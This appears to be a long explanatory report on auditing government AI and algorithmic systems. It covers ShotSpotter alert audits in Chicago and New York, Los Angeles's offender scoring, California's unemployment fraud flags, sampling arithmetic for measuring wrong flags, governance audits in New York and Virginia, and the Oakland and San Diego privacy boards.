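Anyone who read the vendor's reports could have found this fault, and the auditors recorded it before the service had a public launch date. The ministry later told them that its phased launch includes tests with diverse users and that people can prove their identity in person instead. The auditors had not yet verified this.

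### Claims that the auditors accepted

Auditors also take some vendors' claims on trust. In Utah, they accepted Banjo's statement that it used no AI, and they relied on another firm's audit of Amazon's cloud service to judge whether stored data was secure.

Ontario's auditors used one Microsoft product to rate AI websites and recommended another as the alternative. They reported that government staff had visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025 and that 244 of these were unsafe or unsecured, based on a score of five or less out of ten from Microsoft Defender, a security product. They then recommended that the province get staff to use Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site it had approved, which accounted for 6% of use.

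The Auditor General of Ontario describes no independent check of the scores. Reading the data policies of twenty of the 244 sites would have been an easy one. The scores may still be sound, and the province has a contract with Microsoft that protects its data.

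## What do auditors find when they compare a system's output with what happened?

Ontario's auditors took Microsoft's safety scores on trust. When an agency already uses a system, auditors can often do without the vendor's word, because the agency's own files show both what the system produced and what happened next. The method has four steps:

1. List every alert, flag or score that the system produced over a fixed period.
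2. Decide which recorded events will count as showing that the system was right.
3. Match each output to its outcome, usually through a case number that appears in both sets of records.
4. Divide the number of correct outputs by the number of outputs.

None of this requires the vendor's code, training data or cooperation. The second step is hard because an agency's records show what its staff found, which may not be what happened. The third is hard because staff leave out case numbers or copy them incorrectly.

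### Chicago looks up 50,176 alerts

ShotSpotter is a network of sensors that listens for gunfire. An algorithm picks out bangs that resemble shots and estimates their location from the time and angle at which the sound reached different sensors. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018, which made it the company's largest customer.

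For *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General collected every alert that sent officers to a location between January 2020 and May 2021. The city's dispatchers give each incident an event number, and the auditors looked up the codes that officers reported for the outcomes when they finished.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
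|---|---|---|
| Probable gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| Not a crime, but needed a case report | 287 | 0.6% |
| Miscellaneous, no case report | 36,039 | 71.8% |
| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The 9.1% figure treats alerts with no recorded outcome as if officers had found nothing. Among the 41,830 alerts with an outcome, the share is 10.9%, which may be fairer. The auditors' count included about 8,400 alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, very close to the number with no outcome. Dispatchers would have little reason to record the same outcome twice, so the two groups may be mostly the same alerts. By either figure, about nine in ten responses produced no record of a gun crime.

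The auditors then looked for people whom officers had stopped because of an alert. Officers must write the ten-digit event number on each stop report, but in 80% of the matching reports they had written only the last five digits, and the auditors had to reconstruct the rest. The auditors matched 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts and recovered a gun after 152 of the alerts.

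The auditors searched the text of other stop reports for the system's name to find stops the matching had missed. They found 1,366 more reports and read 72 of them, one per quarter from each police district with sensors. Thirteen referred to a particular alert by its number. If that share held for all 1,366, the matching had missed about 250 stops.

In another ten of the 72 reports, officers were not responding to an alert but gave the general frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. In another, officers saw a heavy object in a man's pocket, cited the many alerts nearby, patted him down and found no weapon. A false alarm could therefore add to a neighborhood's reputation for gunfire and do harm long after officers had left the scene, which the count could not show.

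The finding about stops was new, but the main count was closer to a confirmation of earlier work. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, had reported in May 2021 that 86% of responses to alerts produced no criminal case report.

The Inspector General made no recommendations but concluded that the data did not clearly show the system's value to the police. Eight months before the audit came out, the city had extended the contract to August 2023. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, under Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on ending the contract.

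### New York's target rewards false alarms

New York's police first contracted for ShotSpotter in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023. When they renewed the contract in 2021, they set a target: the system had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula:

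score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, even if officers find only firecrackers. In Manhattan in February 2022, for example, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five others. Its score was 105 out of 135, or 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 270 out of 300, or 90%, without detecting one more shooting.

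The auditors used the police department's tracking report, which records whether officers confirmed each alert as a shooting. Officers could confirm a shooting by finding a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or a witness, or through a 911 call reporting it. In the eight months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. The company was meeting its target almost everywhere outside Manhattan at the time.

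Even a rough calculation shows a large gap. Suppose 20% of Manhattan's 105 alerts in February 2022 were confirmed shootings, the highest citywide share in any sampled month. ShotSpotter would then have detected 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41%, and missed or dismissed the other 30. Manhattan was the system's worst borough, and its own share of confirmed alerts might have been higher than 20%. But this calculation counts only confirmed shootings, unlike the contract's formula.

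In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%), found 47 to be something else (5%), and could not tell what had caused the other 771 (82%). Even if only one officer went each time, they spent about 427 hours on the 818 unconfirmed alerts.

Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so without the system the police might never have heard of them. The system produced 28 alerts for each of these 33 shootings, and for each one police spent about 13 officer-hours on unconfirmed alerts, or 26 if officers went in pairs. Whether that time was well spent depends partly on how many of the 33 had a victim, which the auditors did not report.

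Officers also arrived faster after an alert, taking an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The difference of 98 seconds is much smaller than the five minutes suggested by public data comparing alerts with emergency calls of many kinds. The police replied that the true difference was larger because people hesitate before they call. This is plausible, but nobody knows how long they hesitate, and ShotSpotter also took an average of 43 seconds to send an alert.

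The auditors recommended that the police not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The department disagreed, saying it had no time for one before the contract expired in December 2024, though almost six months remained. It did not accept or reject a proposal to publish the share of alerts it confirms, and warned that people unfamiliar with the data could misread it.

The police later signed an extension. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, Brad Lander, the comptroller at the time, refused to register it. He repeated his auditors' findings but gave procedural reasons for refusing: the extension went beyond the three-year renewal the contract allowed, and the police had not obtained the required legal approvals.

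### Is an unconfirmed alert a false alarm?

The company, which changed its name to SoundThinking in 2023, replied that the auditors had used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. It argues that a lack of physical evidence doesn't prove an alert was false, and New York's police made a similar point. A shooter may pick up the casings or use a revolver, which doesn't eject any, and officers searching a dark street may miss evidence.

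In June 2023, officers established that 13% of alerts were shootings and 5% were not. The other 82% were unresolved, so the true share of correct alerts could be anywhere between 13% and 95%.

But the argument also undermines the contract's target. A lack of evidence doesn't prove a gunshot either, yet the formula counts all 771 unexplained alerts as successes. The argument also doesn't resolve Chicago's main concern, which was whether sending officers to alerts produces evidence, because a response that finds none takes the same amount of time whether or not someone fired a gun.

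The two-list method, which can estimate the number of unlisted AI systems, can also narrow the range for the number of real shootings. The first list contains alerts with physical or other evidence from the scene, and the second contains alerts with a 911 call. Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a call and 33 had only other evidence. The auditors did not report how many of the 89 also had evidence from the scene, but the police have the files that would show this. If 45 did, the first list has 78 alerts and the second has 89, and the estimate is 78 times 89, divided by 45, or about 154 real shootings. That is 16% of the alerts. If only ten did, the estimate is about 383, or 41%. Both estimates could be too low, because a long burst of gunfire probably leaves more casings and also prompts more calls.

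A study cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General seems to help the company more, but it can't show that the alerts are real. Carr and Doleac, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2016, found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. If the same were true of New York, 89 calls would imply about 718 real shootings, or 76% of the alerts. But Carr and Doleac used ShotSpotter's data to count the gunfire, so any false alarms in that data would look like real shots that residents hadn't reported.

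Critics mention fireworks more often than any other false alarm, and the company acknowledges the problem in its own description of the system. But fireworks don't seem to explain most of the Chicago alerts that didn't lead to a gun crime report. If reviewers were often mistaking fireworks for gunfire, the share of alerts that led to a report should have fallen around Independence Day. It was 8.1% in June 2020 and 10.5% in July, compared with 9.1% for the whole period.

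The most direct test would be to pick 100 unconfirmed alerts at random and send someone back in daylight to search for casings, knock on doors and ask for camera footage. If this search found evidence of gunfire for 30 of them, New York's minimum would rise from 13% to about 38%. Neither city's auditors tried this, and the company could have offered to pay for it.

SoundThinking's public reply to the New York audit, *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024), opens by citing a recent rise in shootings, not by proposing a better measure. The rise is a good reason to want a gunshot detector, but it isn't evidence that this one works. Clark is the company's chief executive, and Bratton was New York's police commissioner when the city first signed the contract.

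### Los Angeles checks a list of "chronic offenders"

Los Angeles police used a program called Operation LASER to identify people they thought likely to commit violent crimes. Under the 2017 rules, staff gave a person five points for being in a gang, five for being on parole or probation, five for each arrest for a violent crime in the previous two years, and five for each incident involving a gun. They added one point for each "quality police contact," a term the written rules did not define. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers as chronic offenders, and officers might then write to them, visit them or watch them.

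In 2018, after civil liberties groups raised concerns at a public meeting, the civilian commission that oversees the department ordered its inspector general to review the program. The resulting *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) compared the list with the points and arrests supposed to justify it.

Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. For 255 people, the database also broke the points down by category. Of these, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. The 255 were not a random sample, because whether an entry had a breakdown depended on changes to the database's design. Someone with only one arrest for a violent crime may also have been arrested for murder. Even so, a list intended for the most violent offenders clearly included many people who did not belong on it.

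Auditors found the reason when they visited eight police areas. Five took names from officers' informal recommendations, and two did not use the points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Nobody could have found this by examining the scoring formula, because staff were bypassing it. Comparing the system's output with records tests both the formula and how staff use it.

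The inspector general had less success with PredPol, software that marks places where it predicts car thefts and break-ins over the next 12 hours. His staff compared the time officers spent in the marked places with changes in crime. They did not run the natural test, which is to count how many of those places then had such a crime and compare that with places chosen some other way. An earlier published trial had done this, and found that crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those the department's analysts chose.

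That comparison failed because the records disagreed. One system showed that officers spent 3,877 hours in the marked places in the Devonshire area in 2018, and another showed 901. For the Harbor area, the figures were 9 and 373. In January 2019, 74% of visits lasted less than a minute. The two places where officers spent the most time both included police facilities, so the software was probably counting officers arriving for work. The auditors sensibly drew no conclusion about whether PredPol reduced crime, which left the accuracy of its current predictions untested.

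The department had stopped using the offender database in August 2018, before the review began. It ended the rest of Operation LASER within weeks of the inspector general's report. A police spokesman said it did so because the data "was inconsistent," according to Government Technology. The department kept PredPol until April 2020, and the police chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget as the reason for dropping it.

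### California's 600,000 legitimate claims

In December 2020, after reviewing nearly 10 million of California's unemployment claims, Thomson Reuters flagged 1.1 million of them. The Employment Development Department stopped payments on the flagged claims without warning and told people to prove their identity online. In *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises state lawmakers on the budget, reported that 600,000 of the claims were "confirmed as legitimate." Those workers had gone several weeks without benefits.

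At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong. The real share is probably higher, because the other 500,000 claims were not all fraudulent. The department counted a claim as fraud if the worker did not respond to a request to confirm their identity. The analysts pointed out that many workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up after failing to send in their documents. The department's method put fraud in state-funded benefits during the pandemic at $1.3 billion, but the analysts thought the total might have been as little as $100 million.

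There could also be an error in the other direction, because a person who proves their identity has not proved that they lost their job. A few of the 600,000 may have been ineligible for other reasons, though the analysts thought this kind of fraud was uncommon.

The count also leaves out the nearly nine million claims that the consultant did not flag. The department learned which flagged claims were legitimate only because it had stopped paying them. It had no similar reason to check the rest, so these figures don't show how much fraud the review missed.

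The analysts' report confirmed a problem that was already known. KPBS (2022) had reported the 600,000 figure six months earlier while covering a legislative hearing, and claimants had known something was wrong since their payments stopped. At the hearing, one of the analysts warned lawmakers that new anti-fraud contracts would move the department in the wrong direction.

The department told the California State Auditor that it would continue to evaluate and monitor its tools. The state's inventory shows that the department still uses a Thomson Reuters score. The analysts suggested that the department give people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their payments, a remedy that would work even if the tool never improved.

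One proposal is for the State Auditor and administrative law judges to examine a random sample of the claims that the department denies, which would be better than relying on appeals. During the pandemic, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims for procedural reasons such as missing documents. About 200,000 workers appealed, and 78% of them won. That doesn't mean 78% of all the disqualifications were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even a small random sample would avoid this problem.

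### What a sample of 100 claims can show

Suppose a state receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and its tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

That makes 4,900 false positives and 400 false negatives. Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are right, or about 25%.

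A vendor could truthfully say that its tool wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, even if an auditor finds that 75% of the tool's flags are wrong. The vendor divides the false positives by the number of honest claims, and the auditor divides them by the number of flags. The auditor's figure is higher because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the honest claims produces more flags than catching all the fraud would.

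The base rate, the share of cases that are fraudulent, can matter more than the quality of the tool. In the next table, the tool stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

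According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, most of the pandemic's fraud was in temporary federal programs that have since ended, and fraud in the regular state program probably accounts for less than 1% of claims. If a tool that performed well on the federal claims were used on the regular ones, most of its flags could be wrong even though its code hadn't changed. An agency should recheck the accuracy of its flags whenever the mix of claims changes.

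Auditors can estimate how many flags are wrong by checking a small sample. If an auditor picks 100 of the 6,500 flagged claims at random and investigates each one, about 25 will be fraudulent. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that 17% to 33% of the tool's flags are right. That is precise enough for most decisions. An agency that believed 90% of its flags were right would learn that it was badly mistaken. One investigator could probably do the work in a few weeks.

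Missed fraud is much harder to measure, because the 400 fraudulent claims are scattered among 93,500 unflagged ones. A random sample of 100 unflagged claims has about a 65% chance of containing none of them. Finding none would still be consistent with as many as 3% of the unflagged claims, or about 2,800, being fraudulent. In that case the tool would be catching only about 37% of all fraud instead of 80%. Few small offices could investigate the roughly 700 claims needed for a 95% chance of finding even one missed fraud, or the roughly 3,600 needed to estimate the total number of missed frauds to within half of its true value.

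An auditor can find more missed fraud for the same effort by sampling more heavily where fraud is more likely, such as among claims that scored just below the threshold for a flag. But the auditor needs the scores as well as the flags, and this method would not find fraud in claims that the tool rates as very safe.

Differences between groups are harder to measure than the overall share of wrong flags. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 7% in another, so the second group is 40% more likely to face a needless investigation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 2,200 honest claims from each group. A sample of 100 flagged claims isn't enough, because even if 60 of the flags fell on one group, that would mean little unless the auditor knew how many honest claims each group made.

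Good records make this comparison much easier. In the example, 99.6% of unflagged claims are honest, so the auditor can treat them all as honest without much error and needs the true outcomes only for the flagged claims. Among 2,200 honest claims from each group, about 110 are wrongly flagged in the first group and 154 in the second. If the agency records how each flagged case ended and which group each claimant belongs to, the auditor can count these wrong flags from a database without investigating anyone. Otherwise, someone has to reconstruct thousands of files.

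Los Angeles's offender database did not include race, so the inspector general's staff looked it up for each of the 233 people on the active list. Of these, 53% were Hispanic and 31% were Black, compared with 49% and 34% of the people arrested for violent crimes between 2012 and 2018. The shares are similar, but with only 233 people, a modest difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also takes arrests as the standard, so if the police had been arresting members of one group too readily, the list could match the arrests and still be unfair to that group.

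## What do audits of a whole government's AI rules find, and is it put right?

The auditors in Chicago and Los Angeles started from one system and its records. In a governance audit, auditors look at the government as a whole. They ask whether it has rules for AI, whether it keeps a list of its tools, and whether anyone is responsible for checking them. They can establish that an agency never tests a tool for errors, but they don't usually run the test themselves.

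These audits are fairly cheap. Auditors choose a few agencies, ask staff what AI they use and how they check it, read the agencies' policies, and compare what they find with a published framework. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, published one in 2021 that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. On performance, for instance, an auditor might ask who looks at a tool's results and whether the agency decided beforehand how accurate the tool had to be.

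Auditing a handful of agencies is enough to find a missing central rule, because if the technology office never wrote one, every agency lacks it. A sample that small can easily miss faulty systems. If one agency in ten relied on a badly faulty tool, a random sample of four agencies would include one of them only about 34% of the time, and auditors would still have to test the tool to find the fault.

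### Four city agencies and the façade inspectors

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits both the state and the city, has published three reports of this kind. The first, in February 2023, covered New York City's child welfare agency and its police, education and buildings departments from January 2019 to November 2022. It concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework," according to City & State's *State comptroller: New York City agencies are using AI without guardrails* (2023).

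Responsibility had shifted during those years. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, and in January 2022 his successor, Eric Adams, issued an order giving oversight of AI to the new Office of Technology and Innovation.

The most specific finding concerned New York's façade inspections, which buildings over six stories must undergo every five years. The buildings department said it used no AI, but it allowed façade inspectors to use AI tools to look for defects, in addition to the required hands-on inspection, and did not make them report whether they had, The Forum reported. The department therefore could not know how many inspections had involved AI. If a popular tool turned out to miss a certain kind of crack, the department would not know which buildings to check again. The hands-on inspection reduces this risk, although inspectors may look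 less carefully after the software finds no defects.

This discovery is useful and took no technical skill. The audit revealed less about the child welfare agency. Journalists later made much more specific criticisms of the agency's algorithm for choosing families to review.

The audit period ended the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the city's later work, such as its guidance on generative AI, dealt with a technology that city offices barely used at the time of the audit.

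### An exemption at the motor vehicles department

New York State had a written policy, the NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). DiNapoli's second audit, published in April 2025, compared this policy with practice at the Office for the Aging and the departments of prisons, motor vehicles and transportation. One AI use the audit described was monitoring prisoners' phone calls, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

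The auditors called New York State's central AI guidance inadequate. The policy was eight pages long, with two sentences on bias, and the state had no inventory of its AI, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025) reports that of the four agencies, only the motor vehicles department had a policy requiring review, and it had no specific procedures for enforcing that policy.

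The same department had the best rules on paper, but it had exempted its best-known AI tool, a facial recognition system, even though the state's technology office had determined otherwise. California's agencies could also decide for themselves what counts as high-risk, but in New York the central office had taken a position and the department disregarded it.

The department disputed some of the auditors' findings but agreed to make the changes they proposed. In seven recommendations, the auditors asked the technology office to strengthen its policy, train staff and help agencies, and asked the agencies to set up governance structures, audit their systems regularly and coordinate with the office.

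The state's first AI inventory, published eight months later, is a rough test of whether the problems were fixed. It closed one of the gaps the auditors had found, though a state law also required the inventory. But the motor vehicles department left out its facial recognition system, perhaps lawfully, so a New Yorker reading the inventory would not have learned that the system existed.

### New York City after three years

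On August 27, 2026, DiNapoli's office published a follow-up to its 2023 audit of the city. The audit had recommended that the Office of Technology and Innovation adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place to close them. By April 2026 the technology office had "partially implemented" all three recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported. The table combines that account with City & State's.

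| Subject | What the city had done by April 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and use | Developed definitions of AI and published preliminary guidance on generative AI | A definition of acceptable use |
| Coordination | Convened a citywide steering committee | Consistent citywide standards |
| Risk assessment | Started a process | Any obligation to use it |
| Approval | Nothing reported | Requirements for approving a tool |
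| Data, accuracy and bias | Nothing reported | Procedures for data quality, and monitoring of accuracy and bias |
| Inventory | Published a yearly list that agencies fill in themselves | A complete list |
| Complaints | Nothing reported | A formal process for the public |

The city had mostly finished the parts that involve writing documents and holding meetings. The missing parts would require an agency to act before or after it uses a tool. The clearest example is risk assessment, which is voluntary, so an agency that suspects a problem with its tool can choose not to request one.

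The grade "partially implemented" also covers a wide range of progress, from an office that has written a first draft to one that has a single procedure left to finish. Broad recommendations are likely to get this grade because it is hard to say when a city has finished adopting a framework. A narrow recommendation, such as adding a box to the façade inspection form for any AI tool used, would be either done or not done.

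In October 2025, two years after Mayor Adams's AI Action Plan, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation promised new policy documents and training materials "imminently" in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, and in September of that year City & State found that the office had produced no new guidance of its own under him. Days before classes began, the school system, one of the four bodies in the original audit, had still not released its AI guidance for students and teachers.

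The office replied that it was reviewing the findings and that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The number was a record, but the list could still be incomplete.

A better sign is that the City Council passed laws in 2025 requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. In August City Hall said the budget included six positions for it, but the city had announced nothing more about its work.

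Six people would be a real improvement on none, but agencies listed 86 tools for 2025. If a proper examination took one person six weeks, each could do about eight a year, and all six would need nearly two years to examine every tool. The six-week figure is invented and probably low for a bought system. They would also have complaints to handle. The state's audit of the hiring law suggests that they should start by phoning the city's information line themselves to see whether complaints get through.

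### Virginia's ten-month study

Virginia's legislators ordered a wider study in a resolution of December 16, JLARC's *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), which gave the commission's staff seven tasks. They were to find out how state agencies and universities use AI and what opportunities and risks this presents, whether employees have the right skills, and whether state policy allows innovation while limiting risk. They also had to propose a governance structure, review other states' laws, identify parts of the private sector that might need regulation, and consider the capacity of data centers.

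None of the seven tasks was to check whether a particular system gives correct results. The staff could have done this, because the resolution gave them access to all information that agencies held. But the work plan they presented in May consisted of expert interviews and a comparison with other states, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026). This was probably unavoidable with so many subjects to cover in ten months.

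JLARC, Virginia's state watchdog, reported on October 13, 2026, that the state was "falling short" both in preparing to benefit from AI and in guarding against its misuse. The rules were unclear, and agencies had no guidance on how to assess risk, according to *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026). JLARC also called for more expertise, both to oversee the state's own AI and to write laws about AI used outside state government. *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government* (Dickens, 2026) presents this call for expertise as the report's main message.

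The lack of guidance on risk matters more in Virginia than it would elsewhere, because VITA, the state's technology agency, has to approve nearly every use of AI. Without criteria for sorting requests, a transcription program and a tool that affects someone's benefits can wait in the same queue. JLARC wanted criteria based on risk, along with timely updates (Palmer 2026, *JLARC report*). Its staff had already called VITA's registry out of date eleven months earlier.

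VITA had been revising its rules in the meantime. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026) is dated June 2026 but leaves the effective date blank, so some of the fixes may have begun before the report came out. The rest depend on the legislature. Kutner's *Delegate: Virginia will regulate artificial intelligence in 2027* (2026) reports that Delegate Cliff Hayes expects the state to regulate AI in 2027, and several lawmakers from southwest Virginia told Dickens much the same.

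### How many system errors do these reports name?

The published accounts of the three New York reports and the Virginia one describe no specific system errors, such as a tool wrongly flagging a person, matching a face to the wrong name or misinterpreting a prisoner's call. One of the full reports may mention such a case in passing. But a wrong match at the motor vehicles department would have drawn more attention than a missing policy, so the Comptroller would have had good reason to mention it.

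The only errors mentioned in accounts of Virginia's report are mistakes in administering food aid, which JLARC thought AI could help reduce (Scott, 2026, *JLARC: State government 'falling short' in preparing for AI*).

Ontario's audit of May 2026, described earlier, is a useful foreign comparison because it looked at the province's rules and at particular products together.

| Report | Main fault in rules or records | System errors reported |
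|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2023 | No citywide framework; façade inspectors need not report using AI | 0 |
| New York State, 2025 | Thin guidance and no inventory; facial recognition exempted | 0 |
| New York City follow-up, 2026 | Voluntary risk assessments and an incomplete inventory | 0 |
| Virginia, 2026 | Unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk | 0 |
| Ontario, 2026 | No minimum score for accuracy when buying; staff mostly used AI sites the province had not approved | Errors in the notes of all 20 approved AI scribes |

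The auditors did not set out to test the systems, so the zeros don't mean that the systems worked. The audits missed any faults in the tools they covered, and nobody can say how many there were.

### Would the missing rules have prevented anything?

DiNapoli defends these audits by arguing that rules should come first. In an op-ed that Randall (2025) relayed, he argued that better oversight guards against current risks and "prepares governments to adapt to future advancements." But an audit that names no error can't show that the missing rules hurt anyone, so an agency can reasonably ask why it should spend scarce staff time on a framework.

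New York City's experience with its own chatbot gives DiNapoli some support. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which was responsible for the city's AI rules, launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website for city services. State auditors had told the office to write the rules eight months earlier, but it had not finished them. Journalists reported bad answers in 2024. The New York City Comptroller, a separate official from DiNapoli, confirmed the problem in December 2025, when the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot gave inaccurate or inconsistent answers. A compulsory accuracy test would quite likely have found the problem.

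It is less clear that the office would have applied such a test strictly to its own product. Having rules often changes little. New York's consumer department did not use its own workbook for enforcing the hiring law, and Amsterdam's welfare model was still biased after it had gone through almost every check a governance auditor could ask for.

Comparing agencies that have rules with agencies that don't would help settle this, if someone tested the same number of systems in each group. Otherwise, the agencies with rules might seem worse only because their rules made them look for faults.

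A better argument for rules is that they create evidence. Ontario's auditors could report the scribes' errors because the purchasing agency had kept its evaluators' comments, and Chicago's auditors could trace alerts because dispatchers number every incident. No auditor could do the same for New York's façade inspections, because the inspectors don't have to record which tool they used.

If this argument is right, the recommendations most worth pressing are those that leave a record, such as a box on a form, a log of overruled decisions or a test result that the agency must keep. A steering committee gives a later auditor much less to use.

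Governance auditors could also test some of the tools, since they have already chosen their agencies, met the staff and obtained a right to the files. At each agency, they could pick one tool and check 100 of its outputs against what happened next. At New York's motor vehicles department, they could have taken 100 cases that the facial recognition system had flagged as possible fraud and counted how many the investigators upheld. This would have produced only a rough figure for one tool, but it would have given the department a more definite finding to dispute.

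## What do volunteer and part-time boards catch?

Auditors usually leave once they have reported, but the members of an oversight board meet month after month and can question officials in public before a purchase and in the years after it. In Oakland and San Diego, California, the members are volunteers who can only advise their city councils, and they spend much of their time on police technology.

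### A few hours a month

The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) traces Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission to protests against a surveillance center, which the council eventually limited to the port and airport. The commission has nine seats for privacy advocates, technologists and lawyers. Since 2018, any city agency that wants a surveillance technology, even a free one, has had to bring the commission a written policy for using it, according to the Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*. Agencies must also report on each technology every year. The commissioners can tell the council that a technology's benefits outweigh its costs and civil rights are safe, that the city should stop using it, or that the policy needs changes.

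The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission reviews these systems in evening meetings. Its *May 2 Meeting Packet* (2019) scheduled two hours for the meeting, including twenty minutes for a proposed ban on face recognition and an hour for the police department's remote cameras. Its *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 2026 listed at least a dozen items, including a report on video transmitters that the police had not used all year.

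Reports also reach the commission late. The *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026) lists the police department's 2024 report on ShotSpotter, the gunshot detector that Chicago and New York audited, on the agenda for February 2026. A fault from January 2024 could have been two years old before any commissioner read about it. Sometimes nobody comes to explain a proposal. At one meeting, commissioners postponed a drone policy because no staff were there (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2018).

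San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board also grew out of a surveillance scandal. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights that would count traffic and find parking spaces. The police took more than a year to realize that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by the immigrant rights group PANA. After protests, the cameras were shut off in 2020. The city then passed the TRUST ordinance, which requires reviews of surveillance technology, and created the board to carry them out.

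The board first met in March 2023 and inherited a backlog of about 300 technologies. StateScoop reported that its chair told a public meeting that none had been through a full review, and that the city would have to review seven or eight a month to meet its September 2026 deadline. If the board reviewed that many in one two-hour meeting a month, each would get about 16 minutes.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had little help. Its *Support for Establishment of City Data Privacy Analyst Position* (2023) compares the number of data privacy staff in several California cities. San Francisco and Chula Vista had two each, Oakland had one, and San Diego, with 1.4 million people, had none.

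The city dealt with the backlog partly by giving the board less to review. Mayor Todd Gloria proposed amendments in December 2023 because few departments had got a technology through the process, and the council passed a version 6 to 2 in January 2024, KPBS reported. The changes exempted security cameras at public facilities, a police database that Customs and Border Protection can also use, and city staff on federal task forces, according to Courthouse News. Officials said they needed the changes to prevent citywide disruption, while privacy advocates thought they gutted the board's powers, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Signs Sweeping Changes to Surveillance Law*.

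Exempting a camera in a library lobby seems a sensible way to save time. The other two exemptions are harder to defend because they cover areas where local and federal policing overlap, and San Diego's most serious problems involved sharing data with outsiders. The city's Privacy Advisory Board held no meetings between May and September 2024, according to its *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024).

### The board rejects a system with no named vendor

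In April 2023, when San Diego's board had existed for about a month, the city's police gave notice that they wanted license plate readers and 500 new streetlight cameras. A license plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their plates and stores the time and place in a searchable database.

On June 22, all six members present at the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's meeting voted to reject the proposal, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023). The memo they adopted, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, listed what was missing. The police had not named the company that would supply the plate readers, and had named the camera vendor, Ubicquia, only three weeks earlier. Their policies contained nothing useful about who would share the data and no complete list of permitted uses. The members warned that many vendors had data-sharing arrangements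 with immigration authorities or police in other states.

Much less of the memo was about accuracy. A footnote mentioned that plate readers reportedly misread 10% to 30% of plates, and the members objected that the policies did not explain what would happen to inaccurate records. They also wanted to know what the AI features did, since the police had said Ubicquia would use the city's data to train its computer vision model.

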